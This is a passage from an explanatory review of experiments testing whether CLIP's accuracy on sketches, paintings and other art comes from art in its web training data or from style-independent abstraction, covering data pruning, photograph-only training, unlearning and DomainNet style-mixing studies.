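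This result fits the coverage explanation. Shutterstock sells illustrations as well as photographs, while the Reddit images came from forums devoted mostly to photographs. Nguyen and colleagues printed a few random examples from each source, and four of the dozen Shutterstock captions contain the word "vector" or "illustration", while none of the Flickr captions do. They did not count the art in each source, so the link is only suggestive. The result is also weak evidence against abstraction, because a model could learn to ignore style without learning to ignore viewpoint.

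They also trained models on mixed sources. A model trained on 7.5 million Flickr images and 7.5 million LAION images had effective robustness between those of models trained on either source alone. This was still true when they used all 30 million images from the two sources. Changing the proportions moved effective robustness smoothly from one single-source result to the other. A model trained on an equal mix of all six sources was less robust on each test than a model trained on the best single source for that test.

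Nguyen and colleagues explain this with a simple two-class model. Let $\theta$ be the direction that separates the two classes in the training data, and let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the directions that separate them in the standard and shifted test sets. Then

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_2) \approx \frac{\rho_2 \cos(\theta_2,\theta)}{\rho_1 \cos(\theta_1,\theta)}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_1),$$

where $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ measure how cleanly the classes separate in each test set, and $\Phi^{-1}$ stretches the accuracy scale near 0% and 100%, much as the logit does. The fraction is the slope of the line that relates the two accuracies. It is steeper, meaning more robust, when the training direction is better aligned with the shifted test set. Mixing two sources averages their directions, so the slope ends up in between.

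Combining sources did not make a model more robust than the best single source did, as it might have if a wider range of sources pushed the model towards abstraction. This is a fairly weak test of that idea, because most of the sources already contained several manners of depiction. Mixing sources diluted effective robustness, but a larger mixture can still make a model more accurate overall.

### Removing the images closest to the sketches

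Switching from one website's images to another's changes many things at once. In 2023, Mayilvahanan and colleagues instead kept a single source, LAION-200M, and removed images according to how closely they resembled a test set.

The first cuts removed 50, 100 or 150 million images from LAION-200M. Removing the images most similar to ImageNet-Sketch lowered accuracy on that test set much faster than removing images at random, while removing the least similar images did little harm. A model trained on only the 100 million images most similar to the sketches scored 50.2% on ImageNet-Sketch, slightly better than the 48.6% of a model trained on all of LAION-200M. So the half of the data least similar to the sketches did not measurably help the model recognise them.

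In several cases, removing the images closest to the sketches improved accuracy on two datasets of digit images, so those images weren't simply better for training in general.

Such large cuts remove a great deal besides close matches. To make a more precise cut, Mayilvahanan and colleagues asked how well CLIP would do if LAION came no closer to the test images than ImageNet does. Let $s_D(t)$ be the nearest-neighbour similarity of a test image $t$ to a training set $D$, meaning its similarity to the closest image in $D$. They call the collection of these values, one for each image in a test set $T$, the similarity gap:

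$$S(D,T) = \{\, s_D(t) : t \in T \,\}.$$

The aim is to give a large training set $L$ (LAION-200M) the same similarity gap as a small one, $I$ (ImageNet), while removing as few images as possible. The procedure has four steps:

1. Add all of ImageNet's training images to LAION-200M, with captions such as "a photo of a dog".
2. For each test image $t$, find its similarity to the closest ImageNet image, $s_I(t)$. This value is the threshold for that test image.
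3. Remove every training image whose similarity to $t$ is above the threshold.
4. Train a new CLIP model from scratch on what remains.

Suppose one test image is a pencil sketch of a dog, and its closest match in ImageNet has a similarity of 0.62. The procedure gives the following results for four LAION images with invented values.

| LAION image | Similarity to the test sketch | Result |
|---|---|---|
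| Cropped copy of the test sketch | 0.97 | Removed |
| Another pencil sketch of a dog in the same pose | 0.74 | Removed |
| Loose ink drawing of a running dog | 0.60 | Kept |
| Pencil sketch of a teapot | 0.41 | Kept |

The closest image is now the one from ImageNet, at 0.62. The method repeats this comparison for every other test image, so it would still remove the teapot sketch if that sketch exceeded the threshold for a test sketch of a teapot. An important limit of the method is that the ink drawing of a dog, though it is art, stays in the training data as long as it is below all the thresholds.

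Removing images that resemble the test set affects the art test sets far more than the photographs. The closest match is in LAION-200M rather than ImageNet for 97% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch and 87% of those in ImageNet-R, compared with 15% of ImageNet's own test photographs.

### Accuracy after the removal

Mayilvahanan and colleagues made a separate cut for each of six test sets and a combined cut that applied all six sets of thresholds. These are the results for the most relevant cuts, with the cut for ImageNet's test photographs as a comparison.

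| Test set used for the cut | Images removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| ImageNet test photographs | 0.4 million | 68.6% | 49.6% | 72.7% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| All six | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

The 5.4-point drop on ImageNet-Sketch is clearly more than noise. The four cuts aimed at collections of photographs each removed fewer than 400,000 images and left the score between 49.6% and 50.5%. The drop is also large for a cut of only about 4% of the training data, which indicates that close matches do help.

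The close matches can't be the main reason for CLIP's success, though. An ImageNet-trained network with the same accuracy on photographs would score about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. CLIP's advantage over such a network was therefore about 36 points before the close matches were removed and 31 points after. On these figures, the matches account for about 15% of the advantage.

The same is true of ImageNet-R. The pruned model scored 69.5% on it, while an ImageNet-trained ResNet-101 scores about 40%, even though the ResNet is better at photographs. Adding ImageNet's photographs to the training data doesn't explain the result either. When they were left out, removing images that resemble ImageNet-Sketch lowered accuracy on that test set from 48.6% to 43.2%, and removing images that resemble ImageNet-R lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R from 72.6% to 68.3%.

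Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that high similarity between training and test images is not enough to explain CLIP's performance. They also suggested that CLIP uses the scale and diversity of its data to learn features that generalise better, which is close to the abstraction explanation. Their own results make this suggestion look doubtful. CLIP could lose the half of its data that least resembled the sketches without getting worse at recognising them, which would be odd if diversity in general were responsible.

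Another result suggests that the model was learning about art as a domain. The cut for ImageNet-Sketch lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R by 3.5 points, about as much as the cut designed for ImageNet-R. The size of the combined cut implies that the two groups of removed images have at most 2.8 million in common. Most of the images in the ImageNet-Sketch cut were therefore not unusually close to anything in ImageNet-R, but they may have taught the model something useful about drawings generally. The comparison isn't exact, because the ImageNet-Sketch cut removed more images.

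### The art that remained

The procedure makes pruned LAION match ImageNet in the distance from each test image to its closest training image, but not in the number of training images that are almost as close. Mayilvahanan and colleagues counted the training images whose similarity to a test image was more than 90% of that test image's threshold. For ImageNet-Sketch, pruned LAION had 8.9 million such images and ImageNet had about 131,000. For ImageNet-R, the numbers were 7.4 million and 121,000. The researchers expected these images to have a large influence on CLIP's performance.

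Training images can substitute for one another. Suppose a model could learn how people draw dogs from either the thousand sketches closest to the test images or the next thousand. Removing the first thousand would then hardly affect its accuracy, even if it had learned everything it knew about drawn dogs from sketches. The 5.4-point drop therefore measures what the closest images add when the rest are still available, which could be much less than art as a whole contributes.

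Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that the data still contained sketches of other animals and objects, and left open whether CLIP was combining them with photographs of dogs. They also said they had not measured how well CLIP handles an unseen domain. Measuring this would have required a classifier accurate enough to find all the sketches, and a decision about borderline cases such as tattoos and small drawings on photographed objects.

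In 2024, Mayilvahanan and the other four researchers returned to the question with two new colleagues and the texture-based classifiers that the earlier study had lacked. They applied the classifiers to the images that remained after the combined cut. At the strict setting, 6.4% of these images, or at least 11 million, were renditions, which is most of the roughly 16 million that the classifiers had found in LAION-200M. Pruned LAION was therefore no closer to the test images than ImageNet was, but it still contained about 2,000 times as much art.

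The 2024 team said their later findings directly challenged the 2023 conclusion. In their view, CLIP often appears robust on test sets such as ImageNet-Sketch because it was trained on images from the same domain. They also thought their findings made the earlier result of Fang and colleagues more specific by identifying which property of the training images was responsible.

The two papers conflict less than this suggests. The narrow claim from 2023 still holds: CLIP keeps most of its advantage on art when the closest matches to the test images, including near copies, are removed from its training data. This result, like the small number of near copies, is evidence against sample contamination as the main explanation. The 2024 count undermines only the broader claim that the remaining advantage comes from features that generalise beyond the training domains. A model with 11 million renditions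 in its training data could have learned to recognise drawn dogs from other drawings of dogs, including ones like the ink drawing in the example above. The experiment doesn't rule out even the strict version of the coverage explanation, because it wasn't designed to remove every drawing of a dog. Testing that explanation requires removing art from the training data whether or not it resembles a test image.

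## Models trained on photographs with the art removed

In 2024, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the art from LAION-200M, whether or not it resembled a test image, and trained CLIP models from scratch on the remaining photographs. Trained without art, CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions but hardly any on photographs. This is the most direct test so far of whether CLIP needs to have seen art to recognise objects in it, though the filtering also changed a few other things that might have affected the result.

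### A web-scale collection of photographs

The researchers ran their texture classifiers over LAION-200M at the strict setting and kept two sets of images. LAION-Natural has about 57 million natural images, and LAION-Rendition has about 16 million renditions. They left out the other 127 million images, which the classifiers could not place with confidence.

The strict setting makes the dataset purer but smaller. On a test sample, the classifier for natural images found only 44% of them, but 95% of the images it accepted were natural. If the same rate holds for the whole collection, nearly 3 million of the images in LAION-Natural are not natural. The labelling rules also count some depictions as natural, such as road signs with a human figure, objects with familiar logos and naturalistic book covers. Any art left in the training data would help a model recognise art, so the photograph-only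 scores are probably a little too high.

All the models used ViT-B/32, a fairly small version of CLIP whose image network cuts each picture into squares of 32 by 32 pixels. Each model made 32 passes through its training data. Some trained on all of LAION-Natural and others on random subsets of it, the smallest with 4 million images.

Every photograph-only model had a control trained in the same way on an equally large random subset of LAION-200M, with art in its usual proportion. A difference between a model and its control therefore can't come from the number of images, the size of the network or the training method.

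Mayilvahanan and colleagues also cleaned the test sets, keeping only the images that their classifiers confidently assigned to the right group. This cut ImageNet-Sketch from 50,889 images to 34,564 and ImageNet-R from 30,000 to 15,847, but almost every class remained.

### Accuracy with and without art

Each of the largest models trained on about 57 million images. For two of them, the researchers replaced some photographs in LAION-Natural with images from LAION-Rendition. They call these mixtures LAION-Mix.

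| Training set | Natural tests, original | Rendition tests, original | Natural tests, cleaned | Rendition tests, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 36.9% | 22.0% | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random subset of LAION-200M | 37.6% | 40.7% | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| LAION-Mix, 13 million renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| LAION-Mix, 16 million renditions | 36.9% | 41.5% | 38.6% | 42.1% |

The figures for renditions are averages over ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and the five DomainNet domains other than photographs. The figures for natural images are averages over five collections of photographs, including ImageNet's own test images and DomainNet's photographs.

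On the cleaned rendition tests, the model trained only on photographs scored 17.8% and its control scored 39.6%. Swapping 13 million photographs for renditions raised the score from 17.8% to 40.8%, and accuracy on photographs fell by less than one point. Those 13 million were nearly a quarter of the photographs, so most of them must have been redundant for recognising photographs.

The photograph-only model scored 22.0% on renditions in the original tests, about four points more than in the cleaned versions, while the control's score changed by only one point. Part of the photograph-only model's apparent ability to recognise art came from recognising photographs that had been mixed in with the art.

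To compare models of different sizes, Mayilvahanan and colleagues divided each photograph-only model's accuracy by its control's:

$$r = \frac{\text{accuracy after training on natural images only}}{\text{accuracy after training on a random subset of the same size}}.$$

A ratio of 1 means that removing the art did not hurt performance. On the cleaned tests, the ratio was about 1 or slightly higher for photographs and about 0.4 for most collections of renditions. For the averages in the table, it is 17.8/39.6, or 0.45. Mayilvahanan and colleagues report that the gap stayed about the same as the training set grew from 4 million to 57 million images. If CLIP gradually learned to ignore style by training on more photographs, the ratio for renditions should have risen.

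They also compared the models' effective robustness, which allows for differences in accuracy on ordinary photographs. The photograph-only models matched the usual CLIP models on new collections of photographs, but on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch they were much less robust, and much closer to networks trained on ImageNet.

That comparison assumes that ImageNet has too little art to matter. To check, the researchers filtered ImageNet down to about a million natural images and trained ResNet-50 networks on the filtered and unfiltered versions. They found no significant difference between the two sets of networks on any of the tests, so the few renditions in ImageNet don't seem to have helped the networks trained on it.

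### Paintings lose less than sketches

Results differ greatly between kinds of depiction, which an average over seven collections doesn't show. Kempf and colleagues measured these differences in a much smaller experiment. They trained CLIP models on about half a million images, almost all of them photographs, and tested them on DomainNet images of 15 objects, such as lions, pizzas and saxophones. The models had to choose among all 345 DomainNet classes. For comparison, the researchers trained other models on photographs plus one other domain, with the 15 objects included.

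| Domain tested | Photographs only | Photographs plus that domain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 34.1% | 45.5% | 0.75 |
| Infographics | 11.8% | 21.5% | 0.55 |
| Clip art | 20.3% | 37.2% | 0.55 |
| Sketches | 19.5% | 50.3% | 0.39 |
| Quick drawings | 0.8% | 56.0% | 0.01 |

A model trained on photographs was about three quarters as accurate on paintings as a model trained on paintings of the same objects. On sketches it was well under half as accurate as a model trained on sketches, and on quick drawings it was barely better than guessing. The quick drawings can be recognised, since the model trained on them got more than half of them right.

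Stray photographs among the paintings explain only a little of this. About 10% of DomainNet's "paintings" are natural images. If that share holds for these 15 objects, the model still recognised about 27% of the other paintings, even assuming it got every natural image right. A likelier reason is that many paintings resemble photographs. Kempf and colleagues point out that DomainNet's paintings often have about as much detail as its photographs, while its sketches are mostly grey. A network that relies on colour and texture can use the tawny coat and shaded mane that a painted lion usually has, but a pencil outline of a lion has neither.

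Success on paintings is therefore weak evidence of abstraction. If CLIP had learned from photographs to recognise a lion in any style, removing art from its training should reduce its performance only modestly on outlines too. Instead, performance falls most on the pictures that look least like photographs. The coverage explanation predicts this, because photographs resemble detailed paintings fairly closely but quick drawings hardly at all.

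### Mixing photographs and renditions

Mayilvahanan and colleagues used LAION-Mix to study how much art a model needs. They kept the total number of images fixed, varied the share of renditions, and plotted each model's accuracy on photographs against its accuracy on renditions. They defined the best mixture as the one whose point was furthest from the origin. This gives photographs and renditions equal weight, so someone who cared mostly about photographs would choose a different mixture.

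The preprint gives the best ratio of renditions to natural images as 1:3 to 1:1, in both the text and the figure caption. The version that Mayilvahanan and colleagues published at the ICLR conference in 2025 gives the same range in the text, but 1:1 to 3:1 in the caption. The caption probably lists natural images first, which would make the two ranges the same. If so, a model does best on both kinds of image when between a quarter and a half of its training data is art.

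LAION-200M already falls in that range. The sample that the researchers labelled by hand had about one rendition for every two natural images. Web data seems to contain roughly the right proportion of art for a model tested equally on photographs and art, although nobody planned it.

Another experiment started with a fixed number of photographs and added more and more renditions. Adding a small number of renditions improved accuracy on renditions more than adding a much larger number of photographs. Renditions also slightly improved accuracy on photographs, but the benefit soon levelled off. Accuracy on art levelled off in a similar way in the LAION-Mix results above. The first 13 million renditions raised accuracy on the cleaned rendition tests by 23 points, and the next 3 million added only about one more point.

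Models that started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that models learn some features from photographs that also help with art. That would be consistent with recombination, because a model might learn from photographs what many objects look like and then need only a modest number of drawings to learn how drawing changes them.

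Some of this could be because a model trained on more photographs is already slightly better at renditions before it has seen any, so it needs less improvement. The two kinds of image reinforce each other only if each added drawing raises accuracy by more when the model has seen more photographs. The experiment also doesn't separate drawings of the tested objects from drawings of other things, and even a small sample of web art probably includes many pictures of tested objects such as dogs.

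### Other changes the filter made

Removing the art from LAION-200M also removed most of the images that the classifiers couldn't place. Many of these were ordinary photographs, but some combined photographic and drawn elements, such as a photograph of a hand finishing a pencil drawing of an aeroplane. These mixed images could help a model connect drawn objects with real ones. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect them to improve performance and reduce the number of examples a model needs, but did not test this.

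The loss of these mixed images cannot be the main reason for the low score. LAION-Mix also excludes them, keeping only clear photographs and clear renditions, yet its version with 13 million renditions slightly outperformed the random subset. The comparison is fair because renditions make up about 23% of this version and about 26% of the hand-labelled sample of LAION-200M.

The filter may also have changed which objects the model saw, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not balance the classes. DomainNet's classes include angels, dragons and mermaids, which people can photograph only as costumes, toys or statues. Without art, a model loses most of what it could learn about these objects themselves.

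But the photograph-only model did about as well as its control on DomainNet's photographs, which cover the same 345 classes as its sketches. If missing objects were a large part of the problem, it should have done badly on the photographs too. The model had evidently learned what most of the objects look like in photographs but could not recognise them in other forms.

The imbalance matters more for interpreting LAION-Mix, because the added renditions may have included many of the tested objects. The rise from 17.8% to 40.8% shows that art helps a great deal, but not whether drawings of unrelated objects would have helped as much.

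Part of the drop may also come from the text network. LAION-Natural would rarely pair the word "sketch" with an actual sketch, so a model trained on it might represent a drawn dog quite well and still fail to match it with the sentence "a sketch of a dog".

This seems unlikely to account for much of it. Networks trained on ImageNet's labels don't use sentences, and they also classify sketches poorly. Fang and colleagues also found that OpenAI's text network added no effective robustness on art to a model trained on ImageNet photographs. A cleaner check would be to keep the image network from the LAION-Natural model, train a simple classifier on top of it with labelled photographs, and test that on sketches.

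Cleaning the tests may have exaggerated the gap a little. The same two classifiers selected both the training photographs and the cleaned test images, so the cleaned rendition tests contain the pictures those classifiers rated least photographic, which are probably harder than average for a model trained only on photographs. But the effect of art is large on both versions of the tests. The original tests understate the gap because they include some photographs, and even on those tests the photograph-only model scored 22.0% against the control's 40.7%.

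### The accuracy that remains

The photograph-only model's score of 17.8% is poor, but it is about 60 times better than random guessing, which would average about 0.3% on these seven collections. Mayilvahanan and colleagues accept that CLIP generalises slightly from photographs to renditions, though much less than people had assumed.

Some of this success may come from the stray depictions in LAION-Natural, but a simpler source is the features that drawings often share with photographs. A clip-art banana is yellow and curved, and a cartoon traffic light has three coloured circles in a row. A model that has learned these features from photographs will get some drawings right without having a concept of a banana that holds for every style.

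Networks trained on ImageNet had this limited ability long before CLIP. The question in 2021 was why CLIP scored so much higher than they did. The photograph-only models have lost most of that advantage, so their remaining accuracy is weak evidence for the abstraction explanation.

The experiment is strong evidence against the view that CLIP learned to recognise art from the number and variety of its photographs. It also shows that captions and the contrastive objective are not enough, because the photograph-only model had both. It doesn't refute the weaker version of the abstraction explanation, in which a model learns abstraction from art, because removing the art would then also make the model much worse at recognising objects in art.

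The claim in the paper's abstract that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization" is stronger than the evidence supports. Mayilvahanan and colleagues are right that a web-trained model's high scores on ImageNet-Sketch don't show that it can handle an unfamiliar domain. But a model that learned from art to disregard style would still have a real ability. In the body of the paper, they conclude more cautiously that domain contamination contributes substantially to CLIP's performance on renditions.

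### Would larger models behave differently?

The original CLIP trained on about seven times as many images as LAION-Natural contains, and later models have trained on billions. Abstraction might appear only in models larger than any that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained. In the published paper, they reply that they saw no sign of this in their results. The ratio stayed stable as the data grew more than tenfold, and earlier studies had found that effective robustness depends on the kind of training data, not the amount.

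They also expect the result to hold for other network designs and training objectives, based on the work of Fang and colleagues. That work is reasonable evidence about the training method but not about scale, because its clearest comparison of methods used fewer images than LAION-Natural has.

A constant ratio is hard to extrapolate. OpenAI's best model in 2021 scored 88.9% on ImageNet-R. If a ratio of 0.4 still applied, a photograph-only version would score about 36%, close to the ResNet-101's 37.7%. But because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, the usual model has little room to improve once it nears that limit, and any further progress by a photograph-only model would raise the ratio. A higher ratio at very large scale would therefore not be enough to show that abstraction had emerged. Comparing the models' effective robustness, or testing them on harder drawings, would be better.

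Mayilvahanan and colleagues knew of no other work that had trained CLIP on tens of millions of images with the art removed and then tested it on art. There still seems to be no larger CLIP model trained only on filtered photographs. Kempf and colleagues suggested LAION-Natural as a starting point for larger versions of their own experiments, but lacked the computing power to run them.

Kempf and colleagues' results with larger collections also show why the filtering is necessary. They trained CLIP models on DomainNet's photographs combined with each of three collections of captioned images, adding no art of their own. Accuracy on sketches was 19.6% with ImageNet-Captions, 31.5% with the web collection CC3M and 48.3% with CC12M, a larger web collection. The higher accuracy may not come from seeing more photographs, because nobody had removed the art from the web collections, and the researchers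 note that CC12M contains many sketches and pieces of clip art.

A large laboratory could easily run a much larger test. If a LAION collection of 2.3 billion images has the same mix as LAION-200M, the strict classifier would find about 650 million natural images in it. Training one model of the same size on ten times as many photographs would probably take several thousand hours of processor time, judging by what Mayilvahanan and colleagues needed. Training a larger network would take more processor time but would address the objection about scale more fully.

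Mayilvahanan and colleagues doubt that more photographs alone will stop networks from relying on shortcuts such as texture. If a network can recognise furry animals by their fur, another billion photographs of them would do little to make it use other features.

### Making an existing model forget

One can try to make a trained CLIP model forget art instead of retraining it without art. Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* because retraining CLIP without particular domains was too expensive. They mainly wanted to compare ways of fine-tuning CLIP, starting from a model with less knowledge of the kinds of images in DomainNet.

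They began with a trained ViT-B/32 and adjusted it with two aims at once. To preserve its general knowledge, they continued ordinary CLIP training on 595,000 captioned web images. To make it forget, they attached a small classifier to the image network and trained this classifier to tell DomainNet images from random noise. At the same time, they trained the image network to make the classifier fail. In outline, the procedure solves

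$$\min_{\theta}\left[L_{\text{keep}}(\theta) - \lambda \min_{\phi} L_{\text{noise}}(\theta,\phi)\right],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the settings of CLIP and $\phi$ for those of the small classifier. $L_{\text{keep}}$ is CLIP's usual training error on the captioned images, $L_{\text{noise}}$ is the small classifier's error, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between remembering and forgetting. If the procedure worked perfectly, CLIP's internal description of a DomainNet sketch would be indistinguishable from its description of random noise.

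Son and colleagues also fine-tuned a control model on the captioned images without the forgetting step. The last column below gives the difference between this control and the model that went through forgetting.

| Test set | Original CLIP | Control | After forgetting | Drop from control, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet clip art | 64.3% | 67.0% | 53.0% | 14.0 |
| DomainNet sketches | 57.9% | 57.2% | 45.5% | 11.7 |
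| DomainNet quick drawings | 12.1% | 8.2% | 0.3% | 7.9 |
| DomainNet photographs | 80.5% | 80.7% | 73.3% | 7.4 |
| DomainNet infographics | 41.6% | 41.0% | 34.0% | 7.0 |
| DomainNet paintings | 54.4% | 53.9% | 47.0% | 6.9 |
| ImageNet-R | 59.7% | 56.8% | 52.7% | 4.1 |
| ImageNet photographs | 54.2% | 52.0% | 48.8% | 3.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 32.3% | 31.5% | 30.7% | 0.8 |

Accuracy on DomainNet's sketches fell from 57.9% to 45.5%, and on its paintings from 54.4% to 47.0%. Accuracy on its photographs also fell, from 80.5% to 73.3%, because the images that CLIP had to confuse with noise included DomainNet's photographs as well as its art. Compared with the control, the paintings lost slightly less than the photographs, and the sketches lost about four points more. Only that extra loss could be specific to sketches.

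Even this extra loss may have little to do with sketches in general. The model was 0.8 points less accurate than the control on ImageNet-Sketch and 3.2 points less accurate on ImageNet's photographs. Another table in the paper gives lower scores for what appears to be the same model, 27.4% on ImageNet-Sketch and 46.0% on ImageNet's photographs, but accuracy still fell less on the sketches than on the photographs. If the model had lost its general ability to recognise sketches, it should have done much worse on these 50,000 other sketches. The procedure seems to have damaged something narrower, perhaps features peculiar to DomainNet's images.

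Son and colleagues take the lower scores as a sign that the forgetting worked, which is reasonable for their purpose. They also acknowledge that using random noise as the target was a compromise. The original method makes unwanted images resemble data the model has never seen, and such data is hard to find for CLIP.

Making CLIP forget sketches is a much weaker test of the two explanations than retraining it without them. Pushing its representations of sketches towards noise would lower its accuracy on sketches even if it had a fully abstract concept of a dog, because the network would no longer pass on the information needed to apply that concept. A small drop in accuracy would be just as hard to interpret, because the forgetting might be incomplete.

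The model also keeps most of what it learned from art before the forgetting began. Suppose CLIP learned from drawings to recognise dogs by the shape of the muzzle and ears. It would use those features for photographs too, and continued training on captioned images would help preserve them. A model trained from scratch on LAION-Natural can learn such features only from photographs.

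## Models trained with some art but not the style or object tested

Removing the art from LAION-200M makes CLIP much worse at recognising art, but this doesn't show how the art helped. It may have supplied examples of the test objects drawn in much the same way, and it may also have taught the model something about depiction that carries over to new objects and styles. To separate these possibilities, researchers need to control which objects appear in which styles. Kempf and colleagues could do this because they trained small CLIP models on DomainNet, where every class appears in every domain.

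### Four training sets

In the dog-sketch example, the sketch is the test image. All four training sets include photographs of cats and dogs, but they differ in the art they add.

| Training set | Art added to the photographs |
|---|---|
| Photographs only | None |
| Other styles | Paintings, clip art and other non-sketches of cats and dogs |
| Some sketches | Sketches of cats |
| Other styles and some sketches | Both of the above |

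The second set tests domain generalisation, and the third and fourth test compositional generalisation. A separate model, whose training data also includes sketches of dogs, provides the reference score.

In the experiment, 15 DomainNet classes served as the dog and the other 330 as the cat. Kempf and colleagues picked the 15 largely at random from classes with an exact counterpart in ImageNet, allowing only one from each broad category, such as furniture or mammals. The models always chose among all 345 class names.

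DomainNet has no captions, so the researchers wrote them from templates. About half named the style, as in "a sketch of a dog", and the rest used a neutral word such as "image". The researchers also kept the training sets for each tested style about the same size, so a model trained on more styles had fewer images of each.

Son and colleagues trained every model from scratch, mostly on the photographs in ImageNet-Captions, and these small models saw almost no sketches during training. Tests of domain generalisation often start with a CLIP model already trained on web data, then withhold one domain during fine-tuning. Son and colleagues argue that such tests may overestimate CLIP's robustness, since the web data probably already included the withheld domain.

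### Accuracy on sketches

The table gives average accuracy on sketches of the 15 tested classes. "Unrelated classes" are ImageNet classes that match nothing in DomainNet, and their sketches come from ImageNet-Sketch.

| Art added to the photographs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 19.5% |
| Sketches of the other 330 classes | 19.2% |
| Sketches of unrelated classes | 27.1% |
| Other styles | 30.1% |
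| Other styles, and sketches of the other 330 classes | 28.1% |
| Other styles, and sketches of unrelated classes | 36.9% |
| Other styles, and sketches of all 345 classes | 44.3% |

Training on other styles raised accuracy from 19.5% to 30.1%, although the model had seen almost no sketches. This closed 43% of the gap to the model trained on sketches of the tested classes. Adding sketches of unrelated classes raised accuracy to 36.9%, closing 70% of the gap in total.

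These percentages depend on the reference model. A model trained only on photographs and sketches, including the tested classes, scored 50.3%, probably because its training set had room for more sketches. The best mixture without the tested sketches closes 56% of the gap to that score.

The two kinds of art seem to help separately. Adding images of the tested objects in several other styles raised accuracy by 10.6 points, and adding images of unrelated objects in the tested style, sketch, raised it by 7.6. Adding both raised it by 17.4, nearly the sum.

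The first result gives some support to the weaker version of the abstraction explanation, in which a model learns from art to disregard style, but similarity between the styles could also explain it. To investigate, Kempf and colleagues added the other domains to the training data one at a time. Clip art and paintings improved accuracy on sketches considerably, while infographics and quick drawings had little effect or slightly reduced it. When models were tested on clip art, sketches helped most.

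Clip art and sketches both tend to have clear outlines, so the coverage explanation can account for why they helped each other if it counts them as similar. It has more trouble explaining why paintings helped, even though they don't look much like pencil sketches, and why quick drawings didn't, even though they consist entirely of lines. These results are only suggestive, because the order in which the researchers added the domains may have affected how much each one contributed.

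Other styles also helped when the researchers changed the image network or the form of the contrastive objective, although the gain was sometimes small. With one small transformer network, accuracy on sketches rose only from 5.9% to 8.2%. A network trained on class labels instead of captions also improved, from 15.0% to 27.4%, when other styles were added to its photographs.

Closing the remaining gap took all the available sketches of the tested classes. The researchers added these sketches in stages, starting with 5% of them, while keeping the total number of training images fixed. Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line until it reached the reference score. If the models had already learned what a sketched lion looks like and needed only a few examples to connect it with the right word, most of the gain should have come from the first sketches added.

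### Clip art, paintings and infographics

The benefit of training on other styles varied a great deal between domains.

| Domain tested | Photographs only | Other styles added | Other styles and 330 classes in the tested style | Tested classes included too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art | 20.3% | 27.4% | 27.6% | 36.6% |
| Paintings | 34.1% | 33.8% | 34.6% | 41.8% |
| Infographics | 11.8% | 13.6% | 12.7% | 18.8% |

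Results for clip art were similar to those for sketches, with training on other styles closing 44% of the gap. For paintings, training on photographs alone already gave 34.1%, and adding clip art, sketches, infographics and quick drawings made no measurable difference.

This counts against a broad form of abstraction. If training on several styles taught a model to disregard style in general, accuracy on paintings should have risen too. It had room to rise, since a model trained on paintings of the tested classes reached 41.8%. Training on sketches and clip art seems to have helped the models with other simplified pictures but not with paintings. One possible reason is that these models recognised paintings by colour and texture, and line drawings teach little about either.

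### When sketches of other objects do harm

Adding sketches of 330 kinds of object to the training images slightly lowered accuracy on sketches of other objects, such as lions, although one would expect it to help. Accuracy fell from 19.5% to 19.2% when the other training images were photographs and from 30.1% to 28.1% when they included other styles.

These drops are small, about the size of the variation between training runs. Across all five kinds of art, training on the other 330 classes in the tested style lowered accuracy in seven of ten comparisons, but mostly by three points or less. It is safer to conclude only that partial exposure to a style didn't help, which is still surprising.

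Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model might take a shortcut by learning that every sketch shows one of the classes it has seen sketched. Suppose the training sketches include tigers but no lions. Because "lion" is never the right answer for a training sketch, the model can reduce its error by making "lion" less likely for any image with pencil lines. When tested on a sketched lion, it then answers "tiger", even if it has detected the mane.

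To test this, they replaced the sketches of the 330 classes with sketches from ImageNet-Sketch, leaving out every ImageNet class that matched a DomainNet class. The model could still learn that sketches always show certain objects, such as radiators, but "radiator" was no longer one of the possible answers. Accuracy rose from 19.2% to 27.1% without other styles and from 28.1% to 36.9% with them.

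The replacement sketches also came from another collection and covered about 550 classes, so greater variety could have caused the improvement. The researchers ran a second test in which they kept all the unrelated classes and gradually removed the original 330. Accuracy rose as the overlap with the possible answers shrank, except in two of the mixtures they tried. Greater variety seems to help, but overlap separately lowers accuracy.

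The harm is clearer in networks trained on class labels. When Kempf and colleagues added sketches of the 330 classes to a training set that already had other styles, accuracy on the tested sketches fell from 27.4% to 22.2%. With paintings as the tested style, it fell from 35.7% to 28.6%. Adding sketches of unrelated classes instead raised accuracy on the tested sketches to 30.1%. Accuracy may fall less for CLIP because its captions describe more than the class, though the researchers did not isolate that cause.

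The shortcut makes the 36.9% score harder to interpret. A model can still learn a bias towards the objects it has seen sketched, but swapping the sketches removes those objects from the list of answers, so the bias does no harm. The score is a good measure of how much the model can recombine when those objects aren't among the options. In ordinary use, the options might well include both "lion" and "radiator", and the model might then do worse.

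For a web-trained model, this shortcut probably matters most for objects that people rarely draw. Drawings of dogs are so common that a model would not learn to treat "dog" as an unlikely answer for a drawing, but it may learn to treat "radiator" as one.

### The failure on quick drawings

Quick drawings are the simplest pictures in DomainNet, often a few lines on a blank background. CLIP recognised only 4.8% of the quick drawings in the tested classes when its training data included photographs and all the other styles, but no quick drawings. It recognised fewer when the training data also included quick drawings of the other 330 classes.

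| Captions used for DomainNet images | Quick drawings of the 330 classes | Quick drawings of the 15 tested classes |
|---|---|---|
| Half name the style | 50.7% | 1.7% |
| None name the style | 46.2% | 0.7% |

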